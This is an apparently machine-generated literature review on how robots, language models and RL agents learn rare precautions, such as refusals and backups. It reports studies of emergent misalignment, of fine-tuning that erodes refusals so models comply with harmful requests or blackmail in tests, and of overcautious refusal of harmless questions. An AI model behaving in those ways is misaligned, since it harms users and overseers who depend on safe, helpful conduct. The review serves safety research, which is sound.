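Repeating the scarce demonstrations until the behaviors were equally common mostly solved the problem. The robot then performed four of the five behaviors about as well as it did with a balanced dataset. It still did worse at picking up the block on the right, where a switch often blocked the arm, probably because it needed more varied examples. The same remedy may have failed for Zhu and colleagues because their rarest tasks had only five to seven demonstrations and depended on precise positions. When repetition works, the dataset already contains enough information about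 the rare behavior, but training gave it too little weight.

Training that minimizes average error can make a robot neglect a rare precaution. Suppose a robot can learn only one number, how far to swerve, and uses it everywhere. If the expert goes straight in 95 percent of the data and swerves 20 centimeters around an obstacle in the other 5 percent, swerving 1 centimeter every time minimizes the squared error. A neural network that can detect the obstacle can learn to swerve only when it is there. But if the network's average training error is 0.01, its error on a behavior that makes up 1/200 of the data could still be as high as 200 × 0.01 = 2.

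A precaution's share of the recorded moments is what matters, and it can be far smaller than the share of tasks that include the precaution. If each demonstration has 500 moments, and 1 demonstration in 200 includes a precaution that takes 10 of them, the precaution makes up only 1 in 10,000 of the moments the robot learns from.

Automatic reweighting can also favor the wrong behavior. Parekh and colleagues tested Remix, an existing method that gives more weight to data on which the model still has much to learn. It helped the robot learn the underrepresented slider movement. But when a third of the demonstrations were poor, Remix gave them half the weight or slightly more, and most behaviors got worse. A method that emphasizes unusual behavior may therefore emphasize an expert's mistakes as well as their precautions.

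### Rare tasks and rare precautions

A rare task differs from a rare precaution within a task. In the experiments with ten tasks, the robot received an instruction specifying which task to do, and a failure was obvious. When a task calls for a rare precaution, the robot receives only its usual instruction and has to recognize by itself that this case is different. If it omits the precaution, it usually still finishes the task, so the failure is less obvious.

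The lamp task comes closest to a triggered precaution, because the right action depends on a visible condition. But each of the two actions appeared in at least a third of the demonstrations, and neither protected against a loss. Chen and colleagues also varied the scene for a single task, putting a green block into a box, with 50 demonstrations in the most common scene and 5 in the rarest. Success was generally lower in the rarer scenes, but every scene had the same goal and none required a precaution.

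*MobileH2R* (2025) studied an actual precaution, avoiding future obstacles, in a mobile robot that learned from artificial demonstrations to take objects from people. When the researchers removed this precaution from the demonstrations, the robot touched the person in 16.1 percent of trials, up from 10.9 percent. However, they did not test what happens when only a few demonstrations include the precaution.

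*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) used about 4 million driving demonstrations from 23 types of scenario. A small increase in the data for rare scenarios significantly improved driving in them. This suggests that adding a small amount of the right data can help even when the dataset is huge. However, a scenario type can include many kinds of maneuver, and only some of them are precautions.

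These experiments show that robots learn uncommon behavior poorly, but they don't measure how common a precaution has to be before a robot adopts it. None of them kept the number of demonstrations of a single task constant while varying how many included the precaution.

### Moments that decide whether a task succeeds

In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much more some errors matter than others. They kept a trained robot policy fixed and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary that slightly disturbed the robot's movements to make it fail. A second network, the critic, learned to predict how badly the task would end.

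The criticality of a state *s* is then

C(s) = max Q(s, a + δ) − Q(s, a),

where *a* is the expert's action, δ is a small disturbance within a fixed limit, and Q is the critic's prediction, with higher values for worse outcomes. If even the worst small disturbance makes no difference, the criticality is zero. When a robot used a hammer, criticality was highest just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the handle. The robot hadn't touched anything yet, but a small error at that point could make the hammer fall later.

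The team then trained new policies with more weight on critical moments. Success at stacking cubes rose from 68 to 91 percent, at hammering a nail from 61 to 83 percent, and at turning faucets from 39 to 47 percent. Success at inserting a peg didn't improve (26 to 25 percent), apparently because the original policy was already accurate at the critical moments. Average success across the four tasks rose from 48.5 to 61.5 percent.

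With only a quarter of the recorded moments, chosen to favor critical ones, average success was 54.0 percent. A random quarter gave 47.0 percent, hardly less than the full dataset. In these tasks, the choice of moments mattered more than their number. However, one poor choice, weighting moments by how close the gripper was to the object, reduced average success to 2 percent.

On a real robot, weighting raised success from 56 to 76 percent for stacking cubes and from 56 to 88 percent for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Each figure comes from only 25 trials. The adversary also needed 50 attempts at stacking and 150 at hanging to find the critical moments, which would be a problem if failures were dangerous.

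The method has two gaps in handling precautions. It scores only moments that the demonstrations contain, so it can't supply a recovery that they lack. The adversary also makes only small changes to the expert's movements. These changes can reveal that a robot must line up its gripper carefully, but they don't test what happens if the robot skips a step.

### When a shortage of demonstrations leads to excess caution

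Too few demonstrations can also make a robot do nothing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) trained simulated agents to reach a target without hitting a block or a wall. The agents first learned from demonstrations, including some that reached the target and others that deliberately broke the safety rules. They then practiced only within a region they predicted to be safe.

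The agents never earned any reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations in one task, or 50 in another. They often failed to reach the target, and the region they classified as safe shrank with each failure. Eventually they predicted that every movement would be unsafe and stayed where they were. In a third task, where the agent controlled its acceleration, no number of demonstrations was enough.

The researchers fixed this by deleting the latest 25 practice attempts from the training data if the agent had done badly in them. The first agent could then learn from only 25 demonstrations, and the third succeeded with 125. In the main results, the researchers reported rewards rather than accident rates, so those results don't show whether the change made accidents more common. But these agents treated unfamiliar movements as dangerous, so a shortage of data doesn't always lead to neglect.

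More demonstrations can lead to more collisions. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) tested GAIL, a method that trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behavior from the expert's. With more demonstrations, the robot began to copy the expert's direct routes through cluttered areas. Its paths became shorter, but it collided more often because it lacked the expert's precision and GAIL had no explicit penalty for collisions.

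Examples of accidents can help if they are labeled as accidents. In *ConBaT* (2023), a simulated car whose training data included only 21 unsafe examples drove more successfully than almost all of the competing methods. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), a method that used recorded collisions as warnings had fewer collisions than one that cloned only successful trips. Simply mixing the collisions with the successes gave the worst results.

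### Inferring safety rules from safe demonstrations

CoCoRL, a method that infers safety limits and applies them to new tasks, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that learning from few demonstrations leads to neglect of precautions. Lindner, Chen and colleagues designed it for demonstrators with different goals who obey the same rules, such as drivers with different destinations (*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, 2024).

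CoCoRL summarizes each demonstrator's behavior as a list of average amounts. Suppose driver A spends an average of 4 seconds per trip close to another car and no time above a certain speed, while driver B spends no time close to other cars and 2 seconds above that speed. The method isn't given the safety rules, but it assumes that each rule limits a weighted sum of these amounts. If both drivers stay within every limit, so does any mixture of their behavior. For example, it would also be safe to drive like A on half of trips and like B on the other half, which averages 2 seconds close to other cars and 1 second above that speed.

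CoCoRL treats all such mixtures as safe and forbids everything else. Driving that averages 4 seconds close to other cars and 2 seconds above the speed limit might be safe, but the demonstrations don't prove it, so CoCoRL rejects it. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the policy within the safe set that best achieves a new goal.

In a simulated intersection, CoCoRL was trained only on demonstrations of left and right turns, then had to drive straight ahead. It drove safely, and with about 200 demonstrations it also drove well. With fewer, it often found no suitable policy among those it had identified as safe, and stopped before the intersection. Methods that tried to infer the drivers' goals usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and did not keep safe distances. An idealized imitator did better than CoCoRL on familiar tasks, but it had no policy for driving straight ahead.

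With fewer demonstrations, CoCoRL usually infers a smaller safe set and learns a more cautious policy, so its performance drops before its safety does. The safety guarantee is exact only if it uses each demonstrator's true averages. If it estimates them from a limited number of trips, the policy may slightly exceed the limits.

The method also assumes that every demonstrator is safe, that they all follow the same rules, and that someone has listed the relevant quantities in advance. In the driving experiment, this list included crashes and leaving the road. For the database agent, it could include the number of irreversible changes made without a copy. A careful expert's count would be zero even if none of the 50 demonstrated tasks was irreversible, so CoCoRL would reject any policy that made such changes. But CoCoRL could recognize such a policy only by testing it in a simulation that included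 irreversible tasks.

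## Experiments that fine-tune language models on small datasets

A chatbot that refuses harmful requests is taking a triggered precaution. It should answer most requests and decline a few, and the request usually shows which response is right. Developers have trained this behavior with anything from a dozen demonstrations to tens of thousands, so refusals provide much of the evidence on how many examples a language model needs to learn a rare safety step. Unlike an unnecessary backup copy, which wastes a minute, an unnecessary refusal leaves the user without help.

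### Two early experiments with safety examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, most of them from question-and-answer and how-to websites. Only 13 showed how to decline all or part of a toxic or malicious prompt and explain why. People judged the model's answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43 percent of comparisons.

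The team also tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts. It responded safely to 24 of them, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit, which looks more like missing a warning sign than not knowing the rule. In a general sample, 44 of 50 answers did what the prompt asked. These samples are small, and the team didn't test a second model trained on more or fewer safety examples, so the result doesn't show how much the 13 safety examples contributed.

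Zhou and colleagues explain the good overall results with their superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style of response. If so, a few demonstrations should be enough to teach a model to take a precaution it already understands.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers, plus between 100 and 2,000 safe responses to harmful requests, mostly refusals. Without the safe responses, a model with 7 billion parameters responded unsafely to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 safe responses made the model less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced the harm substantially. Scores on general tests hardly changed.

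After fine-tuning on data that included 2,000 safety examples, about 9 percent of the total, the model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, such as where to "shoot a photo". It had apparently learned to react to certain words as well as to actual danger.

The model learned less about refusing harmful instructions when the harmful requests in its training data were phrased as questions than when they were phrased as instructions. A question and an instruction that seek the same harmful information can therefore act partly as different kinds of danger, and a dataset may need examples of both.

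### Varying the number and choice of refusals

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with smaller numbers. They added 50 to 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They chose some sets of safety examples at random. For others, they used only clear refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over different kinds of harm. The harm score in the table runs from 0 to 4 and was 2.37 without any safety examples. The last two columns come from a separate, harder set of harmful prompts.

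| Safety examples | Share of data | Harm score, random | Harm score, chosen refusals | Unsafe responses, random | Unsafe responses, chosen refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 2.16 | 2.07 | 51% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 1.59 | 39% | 31% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27% | 20% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14% | 12% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 9% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7% | 6% |

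This comes close to the experiment missing from the robot studies, because it kept the ordinary data the same and changed the number of demonstrations of the precaution. At 0.5 percent, the frequency of irreversible tasks in the database example, the model had seen 100 chosen refusals but still gave unsafe responses to 31 percent of the harder prompts. A complete absence of such cases can't explain the remaining neglect. It could reflect a preference for complying, or the training set may have lacked some of the kinds of harm in the test.

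Choosing the examples helped most at 100 and 150 and made little difference at 1,000. With another way of choosing refusals, 100 examples lowered the harm score by 41 percent, to 1.39. (The paper's abstract gives the extra data for this result as 0.05 percent, but 100 examples are 0.5 percent of 20,000.)

Other selection methods have also reduced the number of examples needed. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), 700 selected examples made models about as safe as a full set of 40,000 did, while selection by an automated judge required 5,616. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 safe examples per category were enough to match the safety of a comparison model, although the method also used more than 10,000 unsafe examples per category. *DataRx* (2026) favors examples in which the correct response contains a refusal but the model's own response does not. For a database agent, this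 approach would select irreversible tasks in which the agent currently fails to make a copy first.

Selecting training examples only for general quality can also remove precautions. Suppose 100 of 20,000 demonstrations include making a backup copy, and a developer keeps 1,000 demonstrations. Random selection would keep about five of the 100, but a method that prefers demonstrations similar to a set of typical tasks might keep none. *TRIM* (2025), which presents a selection method of this kind, warns that the method can overemphasize narrow behaviors and reduce performance on underrepresented topics. *T-SHIRT* (2025) describes a method that selects examples only for quality, and it leaves safety to future work.

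### Rare cases, shortcuts and prior knowledge

Arithmetic allows a cleaner test of whether a data-efficient learner neglects rare cases. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained two versions of a small language model on 10,000 single-digit addition and subtraction problems. One had already learned from English text without arithmetic, and the other started from scratch. The researchers varied how many of the training problems included a zero, from 1 to 1,024, then tested both versions only on problems with zeros.

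In a separate experiment with no examples of zero, neither version learned to handle it. With 64 examples of zero, or about 1 in 156, the version with prior language training solved more than 60 percent of the test problems. With 1,024, it solved more than 90 percent. On average, it needed 48.5 percent fewer of these examples than the other version to reach the same accuracy.

This is evidence against the idea that data-efficient learners generally neglect rare cases, since both versions had the same arithmetic data and the more data-efficient one did better on the rare case. But ignoring zeros didn't save the model any effort, whereas skipping a backup copy saves a minute. Language training also didn't help until the model had seen some examples of the rare case, which shows a limit of prior knowledge.

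Training on few examples can also lead a model to rely on a shortcut. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, mixed examples of a comparison task into ordinary text. With few examples, small models relied on how often the compared items appeared in the text and never learned the task, but with many, the models learned the correct solution directly. Making all items equally common weakened the shortcut and sped up learning.

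In these experiments, the number of rare examples and their share of the data rose together, so the results don't show which one matters. Anthropic and its research partners found in 2025 that language models of very different sizes needed a roughly fixed number of examples to learn a simple, rarely triggered behavior, however much other training data they had. The description-length calculation also gave a required number of occurrences, not a share. If the same is true of precautions, a developer can discard ordinary demonstrations without weakening a precaution by keeping the demonstrations that include it. Discarding 95 percent of the data at random would also remove about 95 percent of the demonstrations that include the precaution.

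### How ordinary tasks weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can also weaken a precaution that a model already has. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmless data and measured how often they complied with 330 harmful requests. One dataset taught the models to write database queries, another to solve school math problems, and another to summarize chats. The researchers then trained each weakened model on a single refusal.

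| Model | Before fine-tuning | After database queries | After math problems | After chat summaries | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 18.5% | 7.6% | 30.9% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 34.5% | 29.4% | 45.2% | 16–19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 27.0% | 14.5% | 33.9% | 9–10% |

The database queries contain nothing harmful, but every demonstration shows the model doing what the user asked. Llama complied with 5 of the 330 harmful requests before this training and with 61 after it. The cause resembles the missing-case effect, except that the model loses an existing precaution instead of failing to learn a new one. Using fewer demonstrations wouldn't necessarily make this worse, and may even change the model less.

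Researchers have found similar effects in agents. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training on apparently harmless agent tasks made models less likely to refuse harmful ones. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless examples of tool use raised its rate of misbehavior to 15.5 percent in tests where it could leak information or blackmail someone. That study's fine-tuned models did not misbehave in separate tests for scheming.

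How much safety a model loses depends on the model, the task and the measurement. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. The models generally became less safe during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. After five passes, both models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and only the smallest model, with 1 billion, was less safe on average.

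Measurement error also accounted for some of the apparent harm. After training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, some models answered unsafe questions with a single letter or word. An automated judge labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. To find out whether an agent has stopped making backups, a developer should therefore count them directly.

### Why one example can restore refusals

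Zhang and colleagues used a single refusal, a short reply to a question about getting around security checks. Ten passes over this example brought Llama's compliance rate to 0, whichever harmless dataset had weakened the model. Mistral and Qwen ended somewhat below their starting rates. All three models kept nearly all the skill they had gained from fine-tuning.

An algorithm selected the example from 256 refusals so that training with it would bring the model's responses to harmful requests closer to the original model's without changing its task performance. A developer using this method would need the original model and would need to know which requests to test.

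The team's explanation concerns how training changes a model's parameters. For each example, training calculates the gradient, which is how to adjust the parameters to make the desired response more probable. The gradient has a direction in a space with one dimension for each parameter. The researchers used a standard method, singular value decomposition, to split each layer's gradient into components and rank them by size. In Llama 3.1, the 20 largest components accounted for 92 percent of the gradient's total squared size.

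They then compared the main directions in which one general refusal pushes the parameters with those for the whole set of refusals. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the results for three such refusals in four models ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. Different refusals therefore push the parameters in much the same few directions. A single refusal can have most of the effect of the whole set, as if the database queries had weakened a general tendency to refuse.

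The example revived a behavior that the model already had. Llama had refused 98.5 percent of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, and a short reply about security checks contains nothing about how to recognize fraud or dangerous medical advice. The models that Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned had no earlier safety training and needed several hundred examples. Likewise, one reminder might be enough for an agent that used to make backup copies to start making them again, but an agent that never learned when to make them would probably need more.

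Quick recoveries can also result from a difference in answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had become broadly harmful after training on risky financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct it, and it then stayed safe even after more training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Researchers could check the one-example result by training the same models on an equally short answer that isn't a refusal.

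### How long safety training lasts

Further fine-tuning may remove a precaution that looks well established. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 52,000 ordinary conversations and different numbers of safe responses to harmful prompts. They then fine-tuned it on harmless data, either general instructions or chat summaries. The table shows how often the model gave harmful responses. The sets of 1,000 and 5,000 safe responses are random samples from the full set.

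| Safety examples | Before further fine-tuning | After general instructions | After chat summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| All (about 7,700) | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

Training on 1,000 safety examples initially cut the rate of harmful responses by about two thirds. After further fine-tuning on general instructions, however, the model was no safer than one trained without safety examples. With larger safety sets, more protection remained. A small set of safety demonstrations may look sufficient in a test right after training but lose its effect after further fine-tuning.

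The researchers also selected safety examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to those of the later task. With 5,000 examples, the model gave harmful responses 39.7 percent of the time after fine-tuning on general instructions if the safety examples were the least similar ones, and 44.7 percent if they were the most similar. The difference reached about 10 percentage points in a larger model fine-tuned on chat summaries. But with 1,000 examples in the smaller model, a random set led to more harmful responses after fine-tuning on general instructions (56.3 percent) than the most similar set did (48.3 percent).

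Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a model uses the same internal features for similar data, so later training on data similar to its safety examples overwrites what it learned from them. This would be a problem for the database agent, because demonstrations with a backup copy resemble ordinary database work. A developer can't make them very different without removing the situation in which the copy is needed.

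Repeating the precaution in later training is easier. Adding safety examples equal to 3 percent of the later dataset cut the rate of harmful responses from 29.7 to 2.7 percent when the model trained on the full safety set was later trained on chat summaries. When the later training used general instructions, the rate fell only from 32.3 to 21.7 percent.

### Narrow and general solutions to the same data

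A precaution that applies only in certain situations requires a model to learn when to apply it, and fine-tuning doesn't always preserve such conditions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied this for an undesirable behavior by fine-tuning a language model on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. A model can fit such data with a narrow policy of giving bad advice only about medicine, or with a general policy of behaving badly on any subject.

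Ordinary fine-tuning led to the general policy. The model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40 percent of unrelated ones. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Surveyed experts failed to predict it.

Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not teach the model to give bad advice only about medicine. When bad medical advice made up one sixth of the data, the model still became broadly harmful. With smaller shares, it learned neither to give bad advice only about medicine nor to give harmful advice in general very well. The researchers had to cut the bad advice to one twelfth of the data to eliminate harmful answers to unrelated questions, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

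The researchers finally obtained the narrow policy by adding a penalty while they trained the model on bad medical advice. During training, the model also processed questions on other subjects, and the penalty grew as its responses to them moved away from the original model's. They measured this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next piece of text. The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65 percent of medical questions and no harmful answers to the general test questions, so it was capable of learning to limit the bad advice to medicine.

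Fine-tuning adds a set of numbers to a model. To compare the two solutions, the team then scaled this change up and down and measured the training loss at each size. The loss is lower when the model gives the recorded answers a higher probability. They called a solution efficient if it reached a low loss with a small change. The general solution needed a smaller change than the narrow one and had a lower loss even when each was at its best size.

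To measure stability, they disturbed each solution with random noise. If x is the learned change and y is random noise at right angles to it, the disturbed version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y,

where a larger ε means more noise. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster as the noise increased. In another test, the researchers removed the penalty from a model that had already learned the narrow policy and continued to train it on the medical data. It drifted back to the general policy. These results held whether the researchers trained a single vector added to the model's internal activity or larger sets of added parameters.

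In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for other solutions by varying the learning rate schedule. They found no good run that was less broadly harmful at a similar or lower training loss. This supports the view that the general solution is easier to find through training.

The general policy fits even the medical data better, possibly because a conditional policy sometimes fails to detect its condition, though this explanation is untested. Suppose the general policy gives every recorded answer a probability of 90 percent, for a loss of 0.15 bits. The narrow policy gives 95 percent when it detects a medical question, for a loss of 0.07 bits. But if it misses 2 percent of the medical questions and gives the recorded answer a probability of 1 percent for those, its loss on each is 6.6 bits. Its average loss is then 0.21 bits, which is higher than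 the general policy's, although it does better on 98 percent of the questions.

Very small datasets were an exception. When the researchers trained the smallest set of added parameters repeatedly on only about four different examples, the model learned a narrow policy. With a larger set of parameters, this took 15 to 25 examples. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some answered in Chinese, so they may have learned only a few details of the examples. Still, fewer demonstrations do not always lead to a broader policy.

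### What this implies for a conditional precaution

"Copy when the warning sign appears" is a narrow policy too. The results suggest that training could replace it with an unconditional policy, and the data would determine which one. If a developer fine-tunes an agent only on irreversible tasks, every demonstration includes a copy. "Always copy" then fits the data as well as the conditional rule does, and the agent doesn't have to recognize the sign. The agent becomes too cautious, much like the models that saw 2,000 safety examples. If nearly all the demonstrations are ordinary tasks, the unconditional policy that fits best is "never copy", which is far more dangerous.

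The drift back to the general policy also suggests that an agent can lose a condition it has already learned. If later training includes only ordinary tasks, nothing in the data reinforces that condition. The loss of refusals after training on database queries may be an example, although Soligo and colleagues studied drift in the opposite direction, toward applying a behavior everywhere.

There are reasons not to expect the same result for every precaution. In the medical data, the narrow and general policies recommend the same answers, so learning the condition would not improve the model's fit to the data. "Never copy", by contrast, gives the wrong action in every demonstration that includes a copy. Refusal training also shows that models can learn a condition from a modest number of examples. In an experiment by Pham and colleagues, adding 250 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones greatly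 reduced harmful responses.

The model's prior also differs, because earlier training had taught it not to give bad advice, and it had to overcome that training to learn the medical behavior. This may be why 1 part in 12 was hardly enough, whereas the model learned refusals when they made up about 1 percent of the data. Most models have had no comparable training against making backup copies, although users who praise fast work could provide it.

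A general solution can also be the safer one, as with the rule "copy before anything irreversible". A few demonstrations might be enough to teach such a rule, especially if training also covers the reasons for the precaution. Researchers could test this with the methods that Soligo and colleagues used. They would fine-tune an agent to make a copy before deleting a table, then check whether it also makes one before overwriting a disk and whether it starts making unnecessary copies before reading a file.

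## Experiments with agents that learn from success and failure

In the routine version of the database example, making a backup copy saves 9 minutes per task on average. But a reinforcement learning agent can discover this only by skipping the copy and having an accident, and until then the copy looks like a waste of time.

A reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting, unlike an imitator, whose demonstrations are fixed. An agent that soon stops copying therefore also stops collecting evidence about how useful copying is.

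### What a group of attempts teaches

Developers train many language-model agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and training then makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) gives the formula for an attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

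Suppose none of the 16 attempts in a group makes a copy, and each independently has a 1 in 200 chance that the change is irreversible. The probability of at least one accident in the group is then 1 − (199/200)^16, or 7.7 percent. In the other 92.3 percent of groups, all rewards are equal, so the agent learns nothing. In groups with an accident, the agent still doesn't learn to make a copy, because attempts with an accident get negative advantages, while the others, which also skipped the copy, get positive advantages that add up to the same amount.

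The agent can learn about the copy only if it makes one in some attempts. The table shows what happens if it does so in 8 of the 16 attempts, with each minute counting as −1 point.

| Group | Share of groups | Advantage of each copy | Advantage of each harmless skip | Advantage of the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 96.1% | −1 | +1 | none |
| One accident | 3.9% | +0.26 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

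The eight copies have a total advantage of −8 in a group without an accident and only about +2 in a group with one, and groups with an accident are rare. Over many groups, the pressure to skip the copy is more than 90 times as strong as the pressure to make it, although copying is much better on average.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes this problem. In a group of 16, no attempt can be more than 3.87 standard deviations from the average, so a loss of 2 million minutes would have the same effect as one of 2,000. Without the division, the pressure to copy would be about ten times as strong as the pressure to skip. Even then, half of all runs of 17 consecutive groups contain no accident, and a fast learner might stop copying during one of these runs.

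If the task determines whether the change is irreversible, all 16 attempts face the same danger. Only 1 group in 200 then favors copying, and the other 199 favor skipping it just as strongly.

The agent learns to skip the copy because its reward penalizes the minute that copying takes. If the developer rewarded only success, groups of attempts without an accident would have no effect, because every attempt would earn the same reward. The rare group in which an accident made only some attempts fail would favor copying. But if every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are equal again. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes this as an exploration problem, because such a group contains no successful attempt to reinforce. An agent that never copies would have the same problem on an irreversible task, however often it tried.

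### Simulating accidents more often

Developers can make accidents more common in training. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, assumed a simulator in which they could raise the probability of a rare event. The learner corrects for the change by multiplying each result by the event's true probability divided by its simulated probability, a technique called importance sampling.

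If half of the simulated database tasks are irreversible, each irreversible one gets a weight of (1/200) / (1/2), or 0.01, and each harmless one gets 1.99. The estimated cost of never copying is then 1/2 × 0.01 × 2,000, or 10 minutes per task, which is the correct value. The learner sees the loss in half of the tasks instead of one in 200.

The researchers' algorithm also chooses how often to simulate the event, based on how much the event contributes to the total reward. They tested it on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities, in which each link failed about once every 1,460 days. The algorithm simulated a failure of each link about once every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's long-term value settled quickly, while an ordinary learner's estimate varied widely and took much longer to settle. In a smaller test, the ordinary learner did worse than the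 new algorithm even with 2,300 times as many steps of experience.

These experiments estimated the value of a fixed policy and didn't train a better one. The method also requires knowing the true probability of the event and having a simulator that can produce the event. A developer who knows how often database changes are irreversible could use the method to teach an agent about backups, but developers can't use it to oversample dangers they haven't thought of.

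### Remembering accidents

An agent that has learned to avoid an accident may later forget to do so. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this in deep Q-networks, which learn to predict the future reward of each action. These networks usually train on a store of recent experience. Once the agent avoids accidents, newer experience replaces the old accidents in the store, and the agent can drift back toward them. Even in very simple problems, the agents kept returning to catastrophes. Large penalties didn't prevent this, because they disappeared from the store along with the accidents. Such agents lack the lasting caution that the hot-stove effect produces in people.

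The team added a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and old accidents stay in its store of dangerous states. The agent subtracts the predicted probability, multiplied by a constant λ, from its estimate of future reward.

With the fear model, agents learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely in the simple problems. The team also tested it on Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The agents scored higher in Seaquest and Asteroids, and in Asteroids they also lost fewer lives.

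Training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states makes danger look more common than it is. If a database agent has never made a copy, the state just before an unprotected change appears in both the dangerous and the safe store. The fear model would then estimate the chance of disaster at about 50 percent, a hundred times the true rate. This overestimate would help preserve routine copying. The team also proved that an accurate fear model reduces the average reward only slightly if the best policy seldom enters dangerous states. If that policy enters them with probability at most ε, and rewards range from 0 to 1, the reduction is at most λ × ε.

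But the store of dangerous states is empty before the first accident, so the method can't prevent the missing-case effect. A plain-language description of the safety rule can supply the missing information. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) describes using one to train agents on datasets with no unsafe examples.

A learned danger signal may also fail in new surroundings. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) found that agents could perform perfectly in their training environments and still fail dangerously in new ones. Averaging several networks and adding a classifier that blocked dangerous actions greatly reduced catastrophes in a simple grid world, but similar methods made no significant difference in CoinRun, a more complex game. The networks' uncertainty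 did help predict a catastrophe a few steps ahead, which could give an agent time to ask a person for help.

### Learning from the worst attempts

Some algorithms try to reduce CVaR by learning only from the worst attempts in each batch. Suppose a database agent does 400 tasks, makes a copy in half of them, and learns from the worst four. If there has been one accident, the worst four are the accident and three tasks with a copy. The standard algorithm compares them with the best of the four, so the three tasks with a copy have no effect on what the agent learns, and the accident strongly discourages skipping the copy. If there has been no accident, the worst four all lost a minute to copying, so none is worse than the best of them and the agent learns nothing. The agent doesn't learn to save the minute in either case.

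This approach can fail when the safe strategy is hard to find. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem "blindness to success". They demonstrated it in a maze where reaching the target earns 16 points and each step deducts 1. A short path passes through a zone that has a guard in 20 percent of episodes, and the guard takes away 32 points on average. The short path gives the best average score, but a longer one avoids the guard and scores higher in the worst cases.

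The standard algorithm didn't learn the long path because it learned only from the worst 5 percent of attempts. Those usually met a guard or never reached the target, so it didn't learn from attempts that succeeded by the long path. The team proved that such an algorithm can get stuck when many attempts have the same low score. If a quarter of attempts have that score, and the algorithm learns from the worst 5 percent of batches of 400, its chance of escaping within a million updates is less than 1 in 10 million.

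The remedy starts training on all attempts and gradually concentrates on the worst ones, so the agent can learn successful strategies first. A separate method samples dangerous conditions, such as episodes with a guard, more often. In simulated maze, driving and server-allocation tasks, agents trained with both methods learned faster than those trained with the standard algorithm and had better average and worst-case scores. An agent might need the same training to learn a database precaution with many steps, such as making a copy and then testing that it can be restored.

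### Training that favors rare successes

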